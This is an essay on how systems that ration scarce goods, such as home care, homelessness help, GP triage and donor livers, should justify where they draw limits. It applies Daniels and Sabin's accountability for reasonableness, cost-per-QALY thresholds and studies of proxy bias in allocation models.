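# How AI systems that ration scarce goods should justify where they draw limits

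## What it means for an AI system to draw a limit

Rationing means sharing out a good when there is not enough for everyone. Donor organs, hours of home care and same-day doctor's appointments are commonly rationed. Public bodies have long rationed goods through waiting lists, points systems and committees, and they now hand parts of this work to computer systems that score people, rank them, and approve or refuse their requests. Each of these systems draws a limit, meaning a line between the people who receive a scarce good and those who do not.

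People who are denied something because of a limit can reasonably ask why it was set there and who had the right to set it. Health services have the most practice in answering. For decades, specialist agencies have assessed new treatments and said openly which ones public money will not pay for, and scholars have developed theories of fair procedure alongside that work. Both the agencies' methods and these theories apply to limits drawn by AI systems, though they need some adapting.

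### Every allocation has a limit

Markets ration many scarce goods by price. Societies decide that some goods should not be allocated by ability to pay, but they disagree about which ones. Iran, for instance, has a market in kidneys. The political theorist Jon Elster used the term "local justice" for the ways institutions allocate scarce goods outside markets. Sanmay Das, in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2022), introduced Elster's work to computer scientists, who had mostly taken their idea of a good allocation from economics.

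Many of the rules Elster catalogued do not depend on how well off a person is. Examples include lotteries, queues, quotas, and priority for women and children in lifeboats or for the children of alumni in college admissions. Das concentrates on rules that do depend on welfare, because data and prediction can help most there. An institution can serve the people who are worst off to begin with, as most homelessness services in the United States try to do. It can serve those who will be best off afterwards, as some selective public schools do. Or it can serve those who will gain the most, as in battlefield triage, where medics pass over soldiers who will recover unaided and those they cannot save.

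These rules pick different people, and Das does not think any of them is best everywhere. Organ programs commonly favor the sickest patients, even though transplanting healthier patients earlier might give better results overall. Das thinks they do this because people would otherwise feel that society could abandon them. The rules are also local, so one that suits organs may not suit school places. A series of local decisions that each look fair can still leave one group worse off across all of them.

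A limit exists whether or not anyone announces it. If 400 people want 100 places, 300 go without under any method. Queues are probably the most common way of leaving the limit unstated. In October 2025 about 113,150 older Australians were waiting for an aged-care assessment, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. People who are approved then wait again. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home* (2025) describes four priority categories, from urgent to standard, and an interim arrangement for busy periods under which a person may receive 60% of the approved funding and wait for the rest. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists long waits, co-payments, rising service prices and over-reliance on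 hardship processes among the settings that are "all too often accelerating decline". Co-payments also limit who gets care, because people who cannot afford them go without even though nobody has refused them.

Same-day appointments with general practitioners (GPs) in England have also had a limit, though an unwritten one. Patients compete for them in what The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* calls the "8am scramble", which favors people who have free mornings and the patience to keep redialing. An AI system that replaces the scramble replaces one limit with another, so anyone judging the new limit should compare it with the old one, which is easy to forget because nobody wrote it down.

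### Formulas, predictive models and agents

Most of these systems give each person or option a number, called a score, to rank them. The cut-off is the score at which the system stops giving the good. The target is the quantity that a model's builders set it to predict or maximize, such as future cost, survival or benefit.

A fixed formula applies rules that people wrote in advance. Since November 2025 Australia has used one, the Integrated Assessment Tool, to decide how much home-care funding an older person receives. An assessor interviews the person at home and enters answers about mobility, cognition and daily living. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* explains that the tool converts the answers into scores and then applies rules to sort people. The result is one of eight funding levels. The aged-care news site HelloCare (2025) reported that the department insists this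 is a rule-based process and not artificial intelligence. That seems to describe the technique correctly, but it makes little difference to the applicant, since the law gives assessors no authority to replace the result.

With a formula, the same answers always produce the same level, but a consistent decision can still be arbitrary. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness and machine learning, describes two kinds of arbitrary decision, those that vary from case to case and those that rest on no good reason. Its example of the second kind is a coach who picks a track team by the color of the runners' sneakers, a rule that may be applied consistently but has no bearing on winning. Formulas also leave out facts for which their designers made no field. The chapter retells a case from an American program for home caregivers, in which an assessor recorded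 no foot problems for an amputee.

A predictive model learns from past records which facts are associated with an outcome, and someone then chooses a cutoff for its scores. Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit uses such a model to find residents at high risk of homelessness and offer them cash and casework before they lose their housing. The model predicts whether any sign of homelessness will appear in the county's benefits, homeless-service or health records. California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit* reports that the high-risk list held 10,672 people in data from 2019. The unit serves about 700 people a year, at a little over $12,000 per household.

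The score cutoff is only one of several limits in Los Angeles. The model considers only people who have recently used county services, and staff then draw names at random from the high-risk list (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025, *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit*). In the pilot period, staff tried to reach 1,620 of the people drawn and enrolled 335; the others could not be reached, were ineligible or declined. The enrollment rate later rose from 21% to 35%, after the unit set up a dedicated outreach team and changed other procedures. A justification that covered only the model would leave out most of the reasons why a given resident received nothing.

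An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that makes decisions or acts in steps with little human direction. GP Triage (2026), a platform for general practices in the National Health Service (NHS), questions patients online, decides how urgent each request is and where it should go, and can book the appointment itself. Its supplier advertises that clinicians no longer need to sort every request by hand. The NHS has also tested AI triage in its own app. Newton (2026) reported in *AI triage tool cuts GP phone queue by nearly a third* that, in a trial at a Sussex practice, the app directed patients to a GP, a pharmacy or an emergency department, and the number of people queuing by phone fell by 29%. That figure does not show whether the appointments went to the patients who most needed them.

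Agents don't fit neatly into older accounts of automation. The textbook chapter lists software that applies handwritten rules, software that imitates past human judgments, and software that learns rules from data about outcomes. An agent can combine all three. Its operator writes instructions, its language model has learned a great deal of human judgment from text, and its response to an unusual case may not follow any rule that a person chose. An outsider can find a formula's limit in the text of its rules and a predictive model's limit in the cutoff score that somebody picked. An agent may produce no score, and then an outsider can find the limit only by examining its decisions over many cases.

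### How health services put a number on a limit

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the formal evaluation of treatments to decide which ones a health system should fund. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this for the NHS. Its basic unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health or the equivalent, such as two years at half of full health. Preventing the loss of one healthy year to illness also counts as one QALY. Assessors can therefore compare a drug that prolongs life with an operation that relieves pain.

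Assessors then compare a new treatment with the care that patients get already. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER, is the extra cost of the treatment divided by the extra QALYs it brings:

ICER = (cost of new treatment − cost of current care) ÷ (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with current care)

Suppose a treatment costs £10,000 more than current care and adds 0.5 QALY. Its ICER is £10,000 ÷ 0.5, or £20,000 per QALY. The assessor compares this figure with a threshold, the highest cost per QALY that the health system will normally pay. NICE now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000, so this treatment would meet the cost test, though NICE's committees also consider other factors.

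Thresholds exist because money spent on one patient cannot be spent on another. The Center for Global Development's *"Reasonable" Health Technology Assessment* says that a refusal needs to free resources that bring other people at least a proportionate gain. The refused patient can then be given a reason based on other patients' health, which a long queue alone does not provide.

The method has to change for AI systems. NICE judges a treatment for a whole class of patients, using averages from trials. The systems in Australia and Los Angeles sort individuals, and a forecast of what one person will gain is much less certain than an average over thousands. A caseworker may also know the refused person's circumstances well, which makes it harder to excuse an error as a consequence of following a general rule.

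### Accuracy, justice and legitimacy

Critics and defenders of these systems often miss each other's points because they are answering different questions. One question is whether the limit is accurate, meaning that the scores match the target and the system applies the line as its designers intended. In the data behind the Los Angeles model, 24% of the people flagged as high-risk became homeless, against 7% of the whole sample, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Preventing homelessness, a statistical art to predict and measure the unknown* (2025). The model clearly identifies people at higher risk, but it also missed more than half of those who went on to become homeless (56% of the Black residents among them, 63% of the white residents and 65% of the Hispanic or Latino residents). Poor prediction doesn't explain all of these misses, because a shorter list misses more people however good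 the model is.

Accurate predictions of risk also don't show whether the help works. Blackwell and colleagues found that people who enrolled in the pilot used street outreach or temporary housing 71% less than similar people who did not enroll. A broader measure of homelessness was only 14% lower among those who enrolled, a difference that could be due to chance, and enrollment was not random. A randomized trial should give a firmer answer in 2027. Until then, the county can have some confidence that it is reaching people at risk, but much less that they are people its help will keep housed.

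Data alone cannot settle whether the limit is just, because that is a value judgment about what matters or who matters more. The California Policy Lab found that its model was slightly better at identifying Black residents at risk. It chose not to adjust the model to select fewer of them, reasoning that discrimination had historically put Black people at greater risk. Someone could accept every figure in the lab's analysis and still object to that choice, or wish the lab had gone further.

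Legitimacy is the standing to make decisions that others should accept even when they disagree. A dispute in Australia shows that it does not depend only on accuracy. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that a federal department had administered its aged-care assessment tool unreasonably. The investigation did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or how often people received a wrong one, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman objected that assessors could not change a result they judged clinically inappropriate, and that the public could not see how answers turned into funding levels. Those objections would stand even if the tool were right in nearly every case. The minister responsible accepted that the system has failings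 but declined to adopt a broad human override, The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026) reported. The two sides disagree about who should make the final decision, which better predictions would not resolve.

According to the textbook chapter, high-stakes decisions about benefits or credit were rarely left to one person acting alone. Bureaucracies made them, and because individual judgment is opaque and uneven, they required staff to follow written rules, give reasons and let people challenge mistakes. Defenders of automation sometimes reply that human caseworkers are inscrutable too, but that is why these safeguards exist. An institution that hands the decision to software keeps the same duties. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) places responsibility on the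 public bodies that design and use such tools.

The chapter also argues that legitimacy should be considered before other questions of fairness, because debating fair shares within an unjust institution can help to prop it up. That order is sensible, but the questions are not independent. A legitimate body can still set a cruel limit, and it will eventually lose some of its legitimacy if it keeps using a tool it knows to be inaccurate.

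### An invented example

Real systems have incomplete records and long histories, so a simpler, invented case is easier to reason through. An AI agent fills 100 home-support places a month from 400 referrals. It reads each referral, estimates how much the person would gain from a place, and admits people in order of estimated gain until the places run out. Each place costs £4,000, and the agent estimates that the last person admitted will gain 0.16 QALY, equivalent to about 58 days in full health.

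The service therefore spends £400,000 a month and turns away 300 people. If £4,000 is the whole extra cost of a place, the ICER for the last person admitted is £4,000 ÷ 0.16, or £25,000 per QALY. That figure results from the number of places and referrals and the agent's estimates. Nobody chose it, and it could be different next month.

Whoever runs this service owes the 300 an explanation of where the line falls. That person needs a standard of fair procedure, and the best-known candidate is accountability for reasonableness, which Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for health care. The operator then has to choose what the agent ranks people by, set the cut-off, and establish who has the authority to set or move it. The model's allocation judgments need testing before anyone relies on them, and the service needs a policy for exceptions, near-ties and lotteries. It then has to publish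 the limit and the reasons for it, hear appeals, correct mistakes, and check that the agent and its operators follow the rules. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, is piloting AI in decisions about whether to approve treatment in advance, so these demands can be tested on a working program.

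## Fair procedure as a basis for justifying limits

Accountability for reasonableness began with the question of how private health insurers in the United States should decide which new drugs, devices and procedures to pay for. *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels, 2000) described growing distrust among patients and doctors, who often believed that only the "bottom line" guided these decisions. The founding article, *Limits to Health Care* (Daniels and Sabin, 1997), called this the "legitimacy problem for insurers". Insurers are not elected, so they cannot claim a democratic mandate to refuse someone treatment. Daniels and Sabin therefore sought legitimacy in how insurers make their decisions. Companies that supply AI systems for allocating care are in a similar position.

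### From disagreement to procedure

Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism and Intuitionism?*, reconstructs Daniels's argument that health matters because it protects the range of life plans open to a person. A society that cares about fair opportunity should therefore give everyone access to health care, regardless of ability to pay. This principle supports universal care but gives little help in choosing between patients. Chaves and Werle (2023), in *A justiça procedimental e alocação de recursos para a saúde*, discuss the ethicist Ronald Green's case of a 90-year-old man who seldom leaves his house and garden and needs a low-risk operation that could save his life. Many people would want him to have it, but equal opportunity is an awkward reason to give because he is not competing for jobs or public office. Daniels leaves such cases to fair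 deliberation.

Other principles could fill the gap if people agreed on them. Daniels treats three disagreements as typical, and the invented home-support service, which has 100 places a month for 400 people, faces all three. Suppose its last place could go to a woman who can barely leave her bed and would gain 0.12 QALY, or to a man in moderate health who would gain 0.16. The agent ranks by gain, so it picks the man. People who want the worst off to come first will object, though most of them would not choose the woman if her gain were close to zero. They disagree about how much priority she should get, and this amount can't be derived from any theory of opportunity.

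Another dispute is whether many small benefits can outweigh one large one. One applicant might need intensive support that costs £40,000 and would bring 1.5 QALYs. The same money could fund ordinary places for ten other people, who would gain 0.16 QALY each, or 1.6 in total. A service that maximizes health helps the ten, although each of them stands to lose much less than the person it turns away.

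People also disagree about fair chances. The person ranked 101st by the agent gets no chance of a place, even if their estimated gain is only slightly smaller than the 100th person's. A lottery among all 400 would give each person a one-in-four chance, but it would probably improve health less overall.

Some countries with universal coverage have tried to settle such questions in advance by setting up national commissions to write principles for setting priorities. Daniels cites the bioethicist Søren Holm's view that these principles proved too general and unclear in practice. The philosopher Leonard Fleck, who defends democratic deliberation about rationing, accepts a similar limitation. According to *Just Caring* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Fleck thinks that rationing decisions must respect fair equality of opportunity, but that this principle cannot determine exactly how to ration.

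Daniels concludes that people who cannot agree on principles may still agree on a fair way to decide. Those who lose then have a reason to accept the result even if they still think it is wrong. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares this with a fair trial, where we can accept a not guilty verdict as legitimate while believing that the defendant committed the crime.

The argument depends on people agreeing more about procedure than about outcomes. Charlton and DiStefano point out in *The ethical canary* that people disagree about procedure too. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because agreement on procedure only has to be wider than agreement on principles. Few people would defend keeping the reasons for decisions secret or having no way to correct mistakes, whatever they think about giving priority to the sickest.

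### The four conditions

Heinrichs, in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, gives the conditions in Daniels and Sabin's own wording. In substance they are:

- Relevance: the reasons for a limit must explain how the organization seeks value for money in meeting the varied health needs of its population with limited resources. They must rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people accept as relevant. Fair-minded people are those "disposed to finding mutually justifiable terms of cooperation".
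- Publicity: the organization must make its limits, and its reasons for them, accessible to the public. This applies to indirect limits as well as direct ones.
- Appeals: people must have a way to challenge decisions and resolve disputes, and there must be opportunities to improve policies in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: regulation, whether voluntary or public, must ensure that the organization meets the other three conditions.

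The relevance requirement is weaker than it may sound, since a patient can accept that cost is relevant and still think the committee gave it far too much weight. The publicity requirement is broader than many organizations would like, because it also calls for public reasons for indirect limits such as queues and co-payments.

The conditions allow an organization to work out its reasons as cases arrive, as long as it makes them public. Daniels describes them as a middle ground between explicit rationing, which announces its principles in advance, and implicit rationing, which does not.

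The framework soon spread to public health systems. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness: an update*, reported that systems in Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Sweden were applying it, as were parts of the American system. They added that it had helped shape thinking about how NICE should include social value judgments in its work. NICE endorsed the framework, and Badano notes that Daniels typically presents NICE as a successful application of it. By 2017 NICE's committees could weigh the severity of a disease, benefits at the end of life, innovation and the claims of disadvantaged groups against poor cost-effectiveness.

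Decisions in the original setting were easier in one respect than those of an AI system that ranks people. According to an appendix from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, managed-care organizations generally decided whether to cover a new technology without comparing it with other uses of the money, so questions of distributive justice did not arise in the same way. Daniels made a similar point about a study of committees concerned with new technologies in cancer and cardiac care. Those committees had not faced the harder task of comparing different benefits for different groups under a budget, which the home-support agent must do every month.

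### Objections and replies

In *Justice and procedure*, Rid (2009) asked what kind of fairness the process secures and found Daniels "remarkably unclear" about it. Some procedures aim at a result that they can miss, as a criminal trial aims to convict only the guilty. Others, such as a coin toss, make the result fair by themselves. If rationing is like a trial, a person whom the system refuses can object that the result is unjust even though the service followed every rule. If it is like a coin toss, that person can object only that somebody broke the rules.

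Rid concludes that accountability for reasonableness does not exactly fit any of the classic models and is best described as "constrained pure procedural justice". A natural reading is that principles of justice exclude some outcomes and the process chooses among the rest. Daniels and Sabin's update supports this reading, since they write that general requirements of justice, such as non-discrimination, constrain decisions in any case. This clarification also answers Charlton and DiStefano's complaint that rationing is not like tossing a coin, because some outcomes are morally better than others, but it does not meet Rid's further demand for more detailed conditions.

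The relevance condition most needs detail. Andreas Hasman and Søren Holm objected that Daniels and Sabin leave "relevant" reasons undefined. The philosopher Alex Friedman, as Heinrichs reports, gives a fuller version of the problem. Reasonable people disagree about whether a patient's age should count, for instance, because they disagree about whether lives, years of life or the chance of a full lifespan matter equally. Even if they agreed on which reasons count, they could still disagree about how much weight to give each. They also disagree about which disagreements are reasonable. Someone who believes that all life is sacred may find it unreasonable even to propose leaving that belief out, while others think that nobody can expect them to consider it.

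Daniels's best reply is that committees develop an understanding of relevance over time by deciding real cases and explaining their decisions, much as courts build up case law. This is plausible for a committee that considers a few drugs a month and can change its mind, but less convincing for an AI system, which may apply the same weights to thousands of people before anyone checks those weights. The system's operator therefore has to settle more of the reasons beforehand and review them sooner.

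Badano's critique concerns cost-effectiveness, which Daniels treats as one relevant consideration among several. It draws on John Rawls, whose theory of justice Daniels set out to extend to health. Rawls objected to utilitarianism, the view that society should maximize total well-being, because it treats society like a single person. One person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but when a society accepts a loss to one person for the sake of gains to others, the person who loses doesn't receive those gains. Badano argues that cost-effectiveness analysis has the same fault. The applicant who loses 1.5 QALYs so that ten others can gain 0.16 each makes a large sacrifice for people who each have a weaker claim.

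A defender of the framework could suggest that a committee exclude cost-effectiveness as irrelevant. Badano reasonably rejects this suggestion because the relevance condition itself refers to value for money. Adding up benefits is unfair, but that does not make the benefits irrelevant. Badano would instead replace the relevance condition with a "full acceptability condition", which requires decisions to follow principles that nobody seeking mutually acceptable principles could reject.

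A better reply on behalf of Daniels is that the ten people who would each gain 0.16 QALY are individuals too, and each of them can ask why the money went elsewhere. If the strongest single claim always wins, the one applicant must come before a hundred such people, or a thousand, even when the same money could help them all. Many fair-minded people would reject that principle. Full acceptability may therefore rule out every principle, and the dispute about adding up benefits is one of the disagreements that made a fair process necessary. Badano's point about the wording is harder to answer. If "value for money" is part of the test of relevance, cost-effectiveness starts with an advantage that the process was supposed to examine.

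Badano also worries about how decision-makers weigh reasons against one another. The framework supplies no rule for this, so they rely on intuitions they can rarely explain. Custom and vested interests can then sway a decision without anyone noticing, and health agencies work under heavy pressure from drug companies and other lobbies. Publicity gives some protection because outsiders can compare an agency's reasons across cases, but it gives much less if the published reasons only list the factors and the conclusion.

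Other critics say the people affected have too little part in the process. The criticisms Chaves and Werle list include low participation, the risk of technocratic decisions and a lack of means to intervene, though they think the model attractive if suitably adjusted. The four conditions do not themselves give patients a seat on the committee. Commenting on the study of technology committees, Daniels noted that the cardiac committee's single lay member had been less effective than the cancer committee's three, and wanted designers of fair procedures to take that lesson seriously. *Health Technology Assessment, Deliberative Process, and Ethically Contested Issues* recommends including a range of stakeholders so that committees really deliberate about the relevant reasons, and takes cochlear implants for deaf children as its example. Hearing experts and Deaf adults may disagree about whether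 deafness is a problem to be solved, so a committee with no Deaf members could miss a reason it ought to consider.

### Coherence and deliberation

Charlton and DiStefano propose also testing whether an organization's commitments fit together. They take the idea from Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their principles with their judgments about cases and adjust both until the two are consistent. The test covers abstract values such as justice, principles that guide action, standard practices, and judgments about particular cases. A priority-setter that says it favors the worst off but keeps deciding against them fails the test.

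They compare persistent conflict to a canary falling ill in a coal mine, which warns the miners that something is wrong before they know what it is. Not every inconsistency matters, because a new kind of case can unsettle a sound policy for a while. They also do not claim that coherence is enough, since an organization can be consistently immoral.

For *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy* (2024), Charlton and DiStefano coded 20 of the agency's policy documents as they stood at the end of 2021. They found 7 values, 63 principles and 176 standards, and then tried to fit them together. Much of the policy rested on coherent values, but there were conflicts, mainly over how NICE defines cost-effectiveness, gives priority to particular groups, decides what is reasonable under uncertainty, and treats innovation as valuable in itself. Valuing innovation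 in itself could cause trouble because, if an agency pays extra for novelty that brings no extra health, other patients lose health that the same money could have bought.

This part of the study shows that an agency can adopt a well-known framework for fair procedure and still have conflicting reasons. It looked only at written policy, so it does not show whether committees resolved or worsened those conflicts in practice. The test also suits AI systems, because an auditor can run a model on thousands of invented cases and compare the results with the written policy. Auditors can make the same comparison with a committee's past decisions, but only on a much smaller scale.

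A coherence test can reveal a conflict, but people still have to decide which commitment should give way. Küçükuncular and Culyer (2026) argue in *Deliberation for Better Decisions in Health Technology Assessment* that people should discuss such matters. They call formal tools such as QALYs and thresholds indispensable, but argue that these tools cannot by themselves settle questions of relevance, interpretation, fairness or public justification. They think deliberation matters because the evidence is varied and uncertain and people disagree about the values involved. Their argument does not depend on deliberation being virtuous in itself.

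That is a more useful defense than a general appeal to participation, because it shows where deliberation is worth the effort. The home-support service cannot convene a panel for each of its 400 monthly referrals, but it can convene one to decide whether the agent should rank people by gain alone, and reconvene it when an audit or a difficult case gives the panel reason to doubt its answer. Deliberation will not remove the influence of people with vested interests, since they can sit on panels too. A coherence test makes their influence easier to notice, because favors for one group tend to conflict with what the organization says elsewhere.

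### Unequal effects on groups

Heinrichs argues that research on algorithmic fairness has exposed a weakness in the relevance condition. The condition concerns the reasons decision-makers appeal to. But a procedure that leaves out a fact everyone agrees is irrelevant can still produce much the same results as one that uses it, because other facts act as proxies for it.

Kidney transplantation in the United States shows that the problem can arise without AI. The original policy was designed to maximize the QALYs gained from each organ, so it favored close tissue matches, which help transplants last. Because most donors were white and tissue types differ between populations, people of color received fewer transplants. The policy did not mention ethnicity, and fair-minded people could accept its rationale. A later policy gave tissue matching less weight, which improved access for people of color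 but gained fewer QALYs overall.

NarxCare, an American prescription-monitoring system, has similar effects through a predictive model. Its builders meant it to detect drug misuse, and doctors then began to consult it before prescribing pain medication. It predicted misuse when people visited several doctors or pharmacies, traveled a long way or paid in cash. These signs may be connected with misuse, but they also describe people who live far from a specialist, need several specialists or lack good insurance. Heinrichs cites research by Jennifer Oliva and Angela Kilby which found that the system affected women, people of color and rural patients, among others, significantly more than other people.

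Heinrichs would add to the relevance condition a duty for decision-makers to measure how their criteria affect different groups. Algorithms can help by measuring the effects a policy would have before anyone applies it. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong had already suggested telling the public, in non-technical language, which groups an algorithm will affect and how. Heinrichs replies that somebody has to gather that knowledge first.

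Heinrichs's amendment is worth adopting because it requires somebody to look for evidence of unequal effects, rather than leaving those effects as a possible ground for complaint. Defenders of the original framework can fairly say that Daniels and Sabin already require decisions not to discriminate, and that new evidence of unequal effects should lead to revision, but neither point obliges anyone to look for that evidence. *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* (Dupras, Dubé and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of what can happen when nobody has to. Of 58 published genetic studies that used two large health databases, 45 left out data from minority groups, and 31 of those gave no reason.

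Once an unequal effect has been measured, someone still has to decide what to do about it. In the kidney case, that meant choosing between more years of life overall and more equal access. Measures of fairness can also conflict. Heinrichs describes COMPAS, an American system that predicts whether people will reoffend. It was equally accurate across ethnic groups by one measure, yet people of color who did not reoffend were twice as likely to be wrongly rated high-risk. Choosing the measure is therefore a value judgment that needs a fair process. Heinrichs adds that the measuring tools may also be distorted if the groups concerned had no part in designing them.

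### When the decision-maker is a model

Daniels and Sabin wrote for organizations in which people deliberate. Committee members may conceal their motives, but they can at least give the reasons on which they acted. When a model produces the decisions, people usually supply the reasons, so the organization that uses it has to make sure that the reasons match the decisions.

To meet the relevance condition, the organization needs reasons for the target, the facts the model uses and the cut-off. A statistical association is not enough. Distance from a doctor may help to predict drug misuse, but living in the countryside is not a good enough reason to limit treatment for a patient in pain. Heinrichs's amendment also requires the organization to measure who loses under each version of the model it considers.

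An AI agent's written instructions may not describe how it actually weighs a case. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) develops methods for measuring whether a language model reasons as a particular organization does. Such a measurement could show that an agent follows the policy its operator has given reasons for, but not that the policy is good. According to the paper, the same methods could align a model with an organization whose policies are discriminatory.

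Publicity does not require the operator to explain every calculation inside the model. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports the argument that justice in health care requires good reasons for decisions and opportunities to challenge them, but has never required full transparency about how medical tools work. That seems right for the limit as a whole, though a refused applicant will usually also need some explanation of the individual decision. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* lists what to publish about a clinical system: what it should optimize, which trade-offs its operators accepted, why they preferred AI to the feasible alternatives, and which uses they have not authorized. For the home-support service, the trade-offs would include ranking people by gain and giving no extra priority to those in the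 worst health.

Appeals must be able to change the rules as well as the individual result. A successful argument can change a committee member's mind, which may benefit the next applicant, but a model will usually repeat a mistake until someone changes its instructions, data or cut-off. The condition therefore requires a person with the authority to correct the decision and a way for repeated corrections to change the system. The Australian assessors who could not alter a result they judged inappropriate lacked that authority. Where a model only supplies evidence to a human committee, people may need to challenge that evidence earlier. *Pre-deliberative contestability for AI in health technology assessment* (2026) proposes letting people dispute AI-derived inputs before a committee relies on them, though nobody has yet tested the proposal.

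Enforcement is harder if nobody can reconstruct what the system did. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* reports that courts may struggle to trace how an automated system reached a decision, which legal reasons supported it, or even whether its output counts as a decision they can review. An operator therefore needs to record the model version, the instructions, the information about the applicant and any human changes. Someone other than the supplier needs access to those records and the power to suspend the system. Dupras and colleagues suggest building enforcement into reviews that researchers must already pass, such as funding and ethics approval. Public bodies could do the same when they buy an AI system or renew its contract. They would also need to check again after each update, because a new version of a model can move the limit without anyone deciding to.

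## Choosing what people are ranked by

An operator has to decide what its scores measure before it can set a cut-off. The home-support agent ranks 400 people by how much each would gain from a place. Its operator could instead have chosen how ill they are, how long they have waited or how much hospital care they are likely to need, and each would put a different hundred people at the top. This choice is a value judgment, usually the first in building such a system. It is easy to miss because the people who make it often think they are only deciding which data to use.

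Builders also make other value judgments that are easy to miss. They choose how many years of benefit to count and how to score pain or immobility. They train the model on the records they have, which leave some people out, and they give it no inputs for some facts that matter a great deal to applicants.

### Cost as a proxy for need

American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs, then offer those patients extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and compared their scores with their medical records.

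The hospital automatically put patients forward for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it asked their own doctors to consider whether the program would help.

Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more signs of uncontrolled illness, such as high blood pressure.

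The gap arose because the software, which did not use race, was built to predict future health care costs. Its builders used cost as a proxy for health need because sicker people generally cost more. But patients generate costs only when they get care, and Black patients had less access to it. They cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against actual costs would have revealed little wrong.

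To estimate the size of the problem, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of the patients selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model with a better target would not close the whole gap, because it would still have to predict illness from imperfect records. The researchers therefore also trained their own models on the same data, using different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. This comparison is more useful than the simulation to an operator deciding whether to change its target.

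The researchers then worked with the software's maker on a target that combined health with cost. The new target reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%. All these figures describe one product and one hospital about a decade ago, so they are weak evidence about what hospitals buy now.

Cost was an understandable choice because every insured patient has a cost record and dollars are easy to add up. If the program's purpose had been to save money, its managers could have defended the target openly, and patients could have argued about whether that purpose was a good one. But the program was supposed to find people who needed care, which made cost much harder to defend.

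### Five years of benefit from a liver

The United Kingdom has had a similar argument about donated livers, but the dispute there was over the choice of a time period. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme in March 2018. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, explains that livers previously went to transplant centers by region, and each center chose among its patients by need. The new scheme ranks most adults on a national list by a Transplant Benefit Score. It covers livers from donors who died from loss of brain function, while centers still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts had stopped.

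NHS Blood and Transplant calculates the score from two predictions:

Transplant Benefit Score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list

The score stops counting after five years, or about 1,826 days, so younger patients get no credit for the decades they could live with a new liver. Among patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, median predicted survival with a transplant was 1,599 days for people aged 60 or over and 1,573 days for those aged 25 to 49, both close to the maximum. Without a transplant, it was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. The older patients' median score was therefore almost twice as high, at 1,317 days against 706, although the two groups were equally ill by standard measures of liver disease.

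Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, point out that predicted survival after a transplant hardly affects the ranking, even though the scheme's designers gave survival after transplant as the main reason for replacing the old system. Nearly everyone's predicted survival after a transplant is close to the maximum, so the score mostly measures how soon people will die without one.

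The Edinburgh figures come from modeling that combined patient records with synthetic data, so they are better evidence of how the formula works than of who received livers. Waiting times give some evidence of who received them. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported in 2023 that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Before the scheme, the gap was about 40 days for people aged 26 to 39. The liver specialist Palak Trivedi told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh modeling supports a weaker claim, that many younger patients needed extremely severe disease to reach a score at which an offer was likely. Some older patients could reach that score with disease below the usual minimum severity for joining the list.

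In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group objected that a five-year limit would understate what younger people stood to gain, and that a long wait could deprive them of a career or a family. The designers chose five years because they had no data for a longer period. Narayanan and colleagues think the designers may not have realized how large the effect would be, and do not accuse them of carelessness. But they note that public information about the score described its 28 inputs in some detail. People who look for discrimination tend to examine such inputs and may never ask what the model predicts.

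Olive McGowan, chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, defended the scheme to the BBC, saying it had to prevent deaths on the waiting list and give livers to those most in need. In the previous year, 69 people had died waiting. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said staff constantly monitored the algorithm and could change it, but that any adjustment to help one group would disadvantage another.

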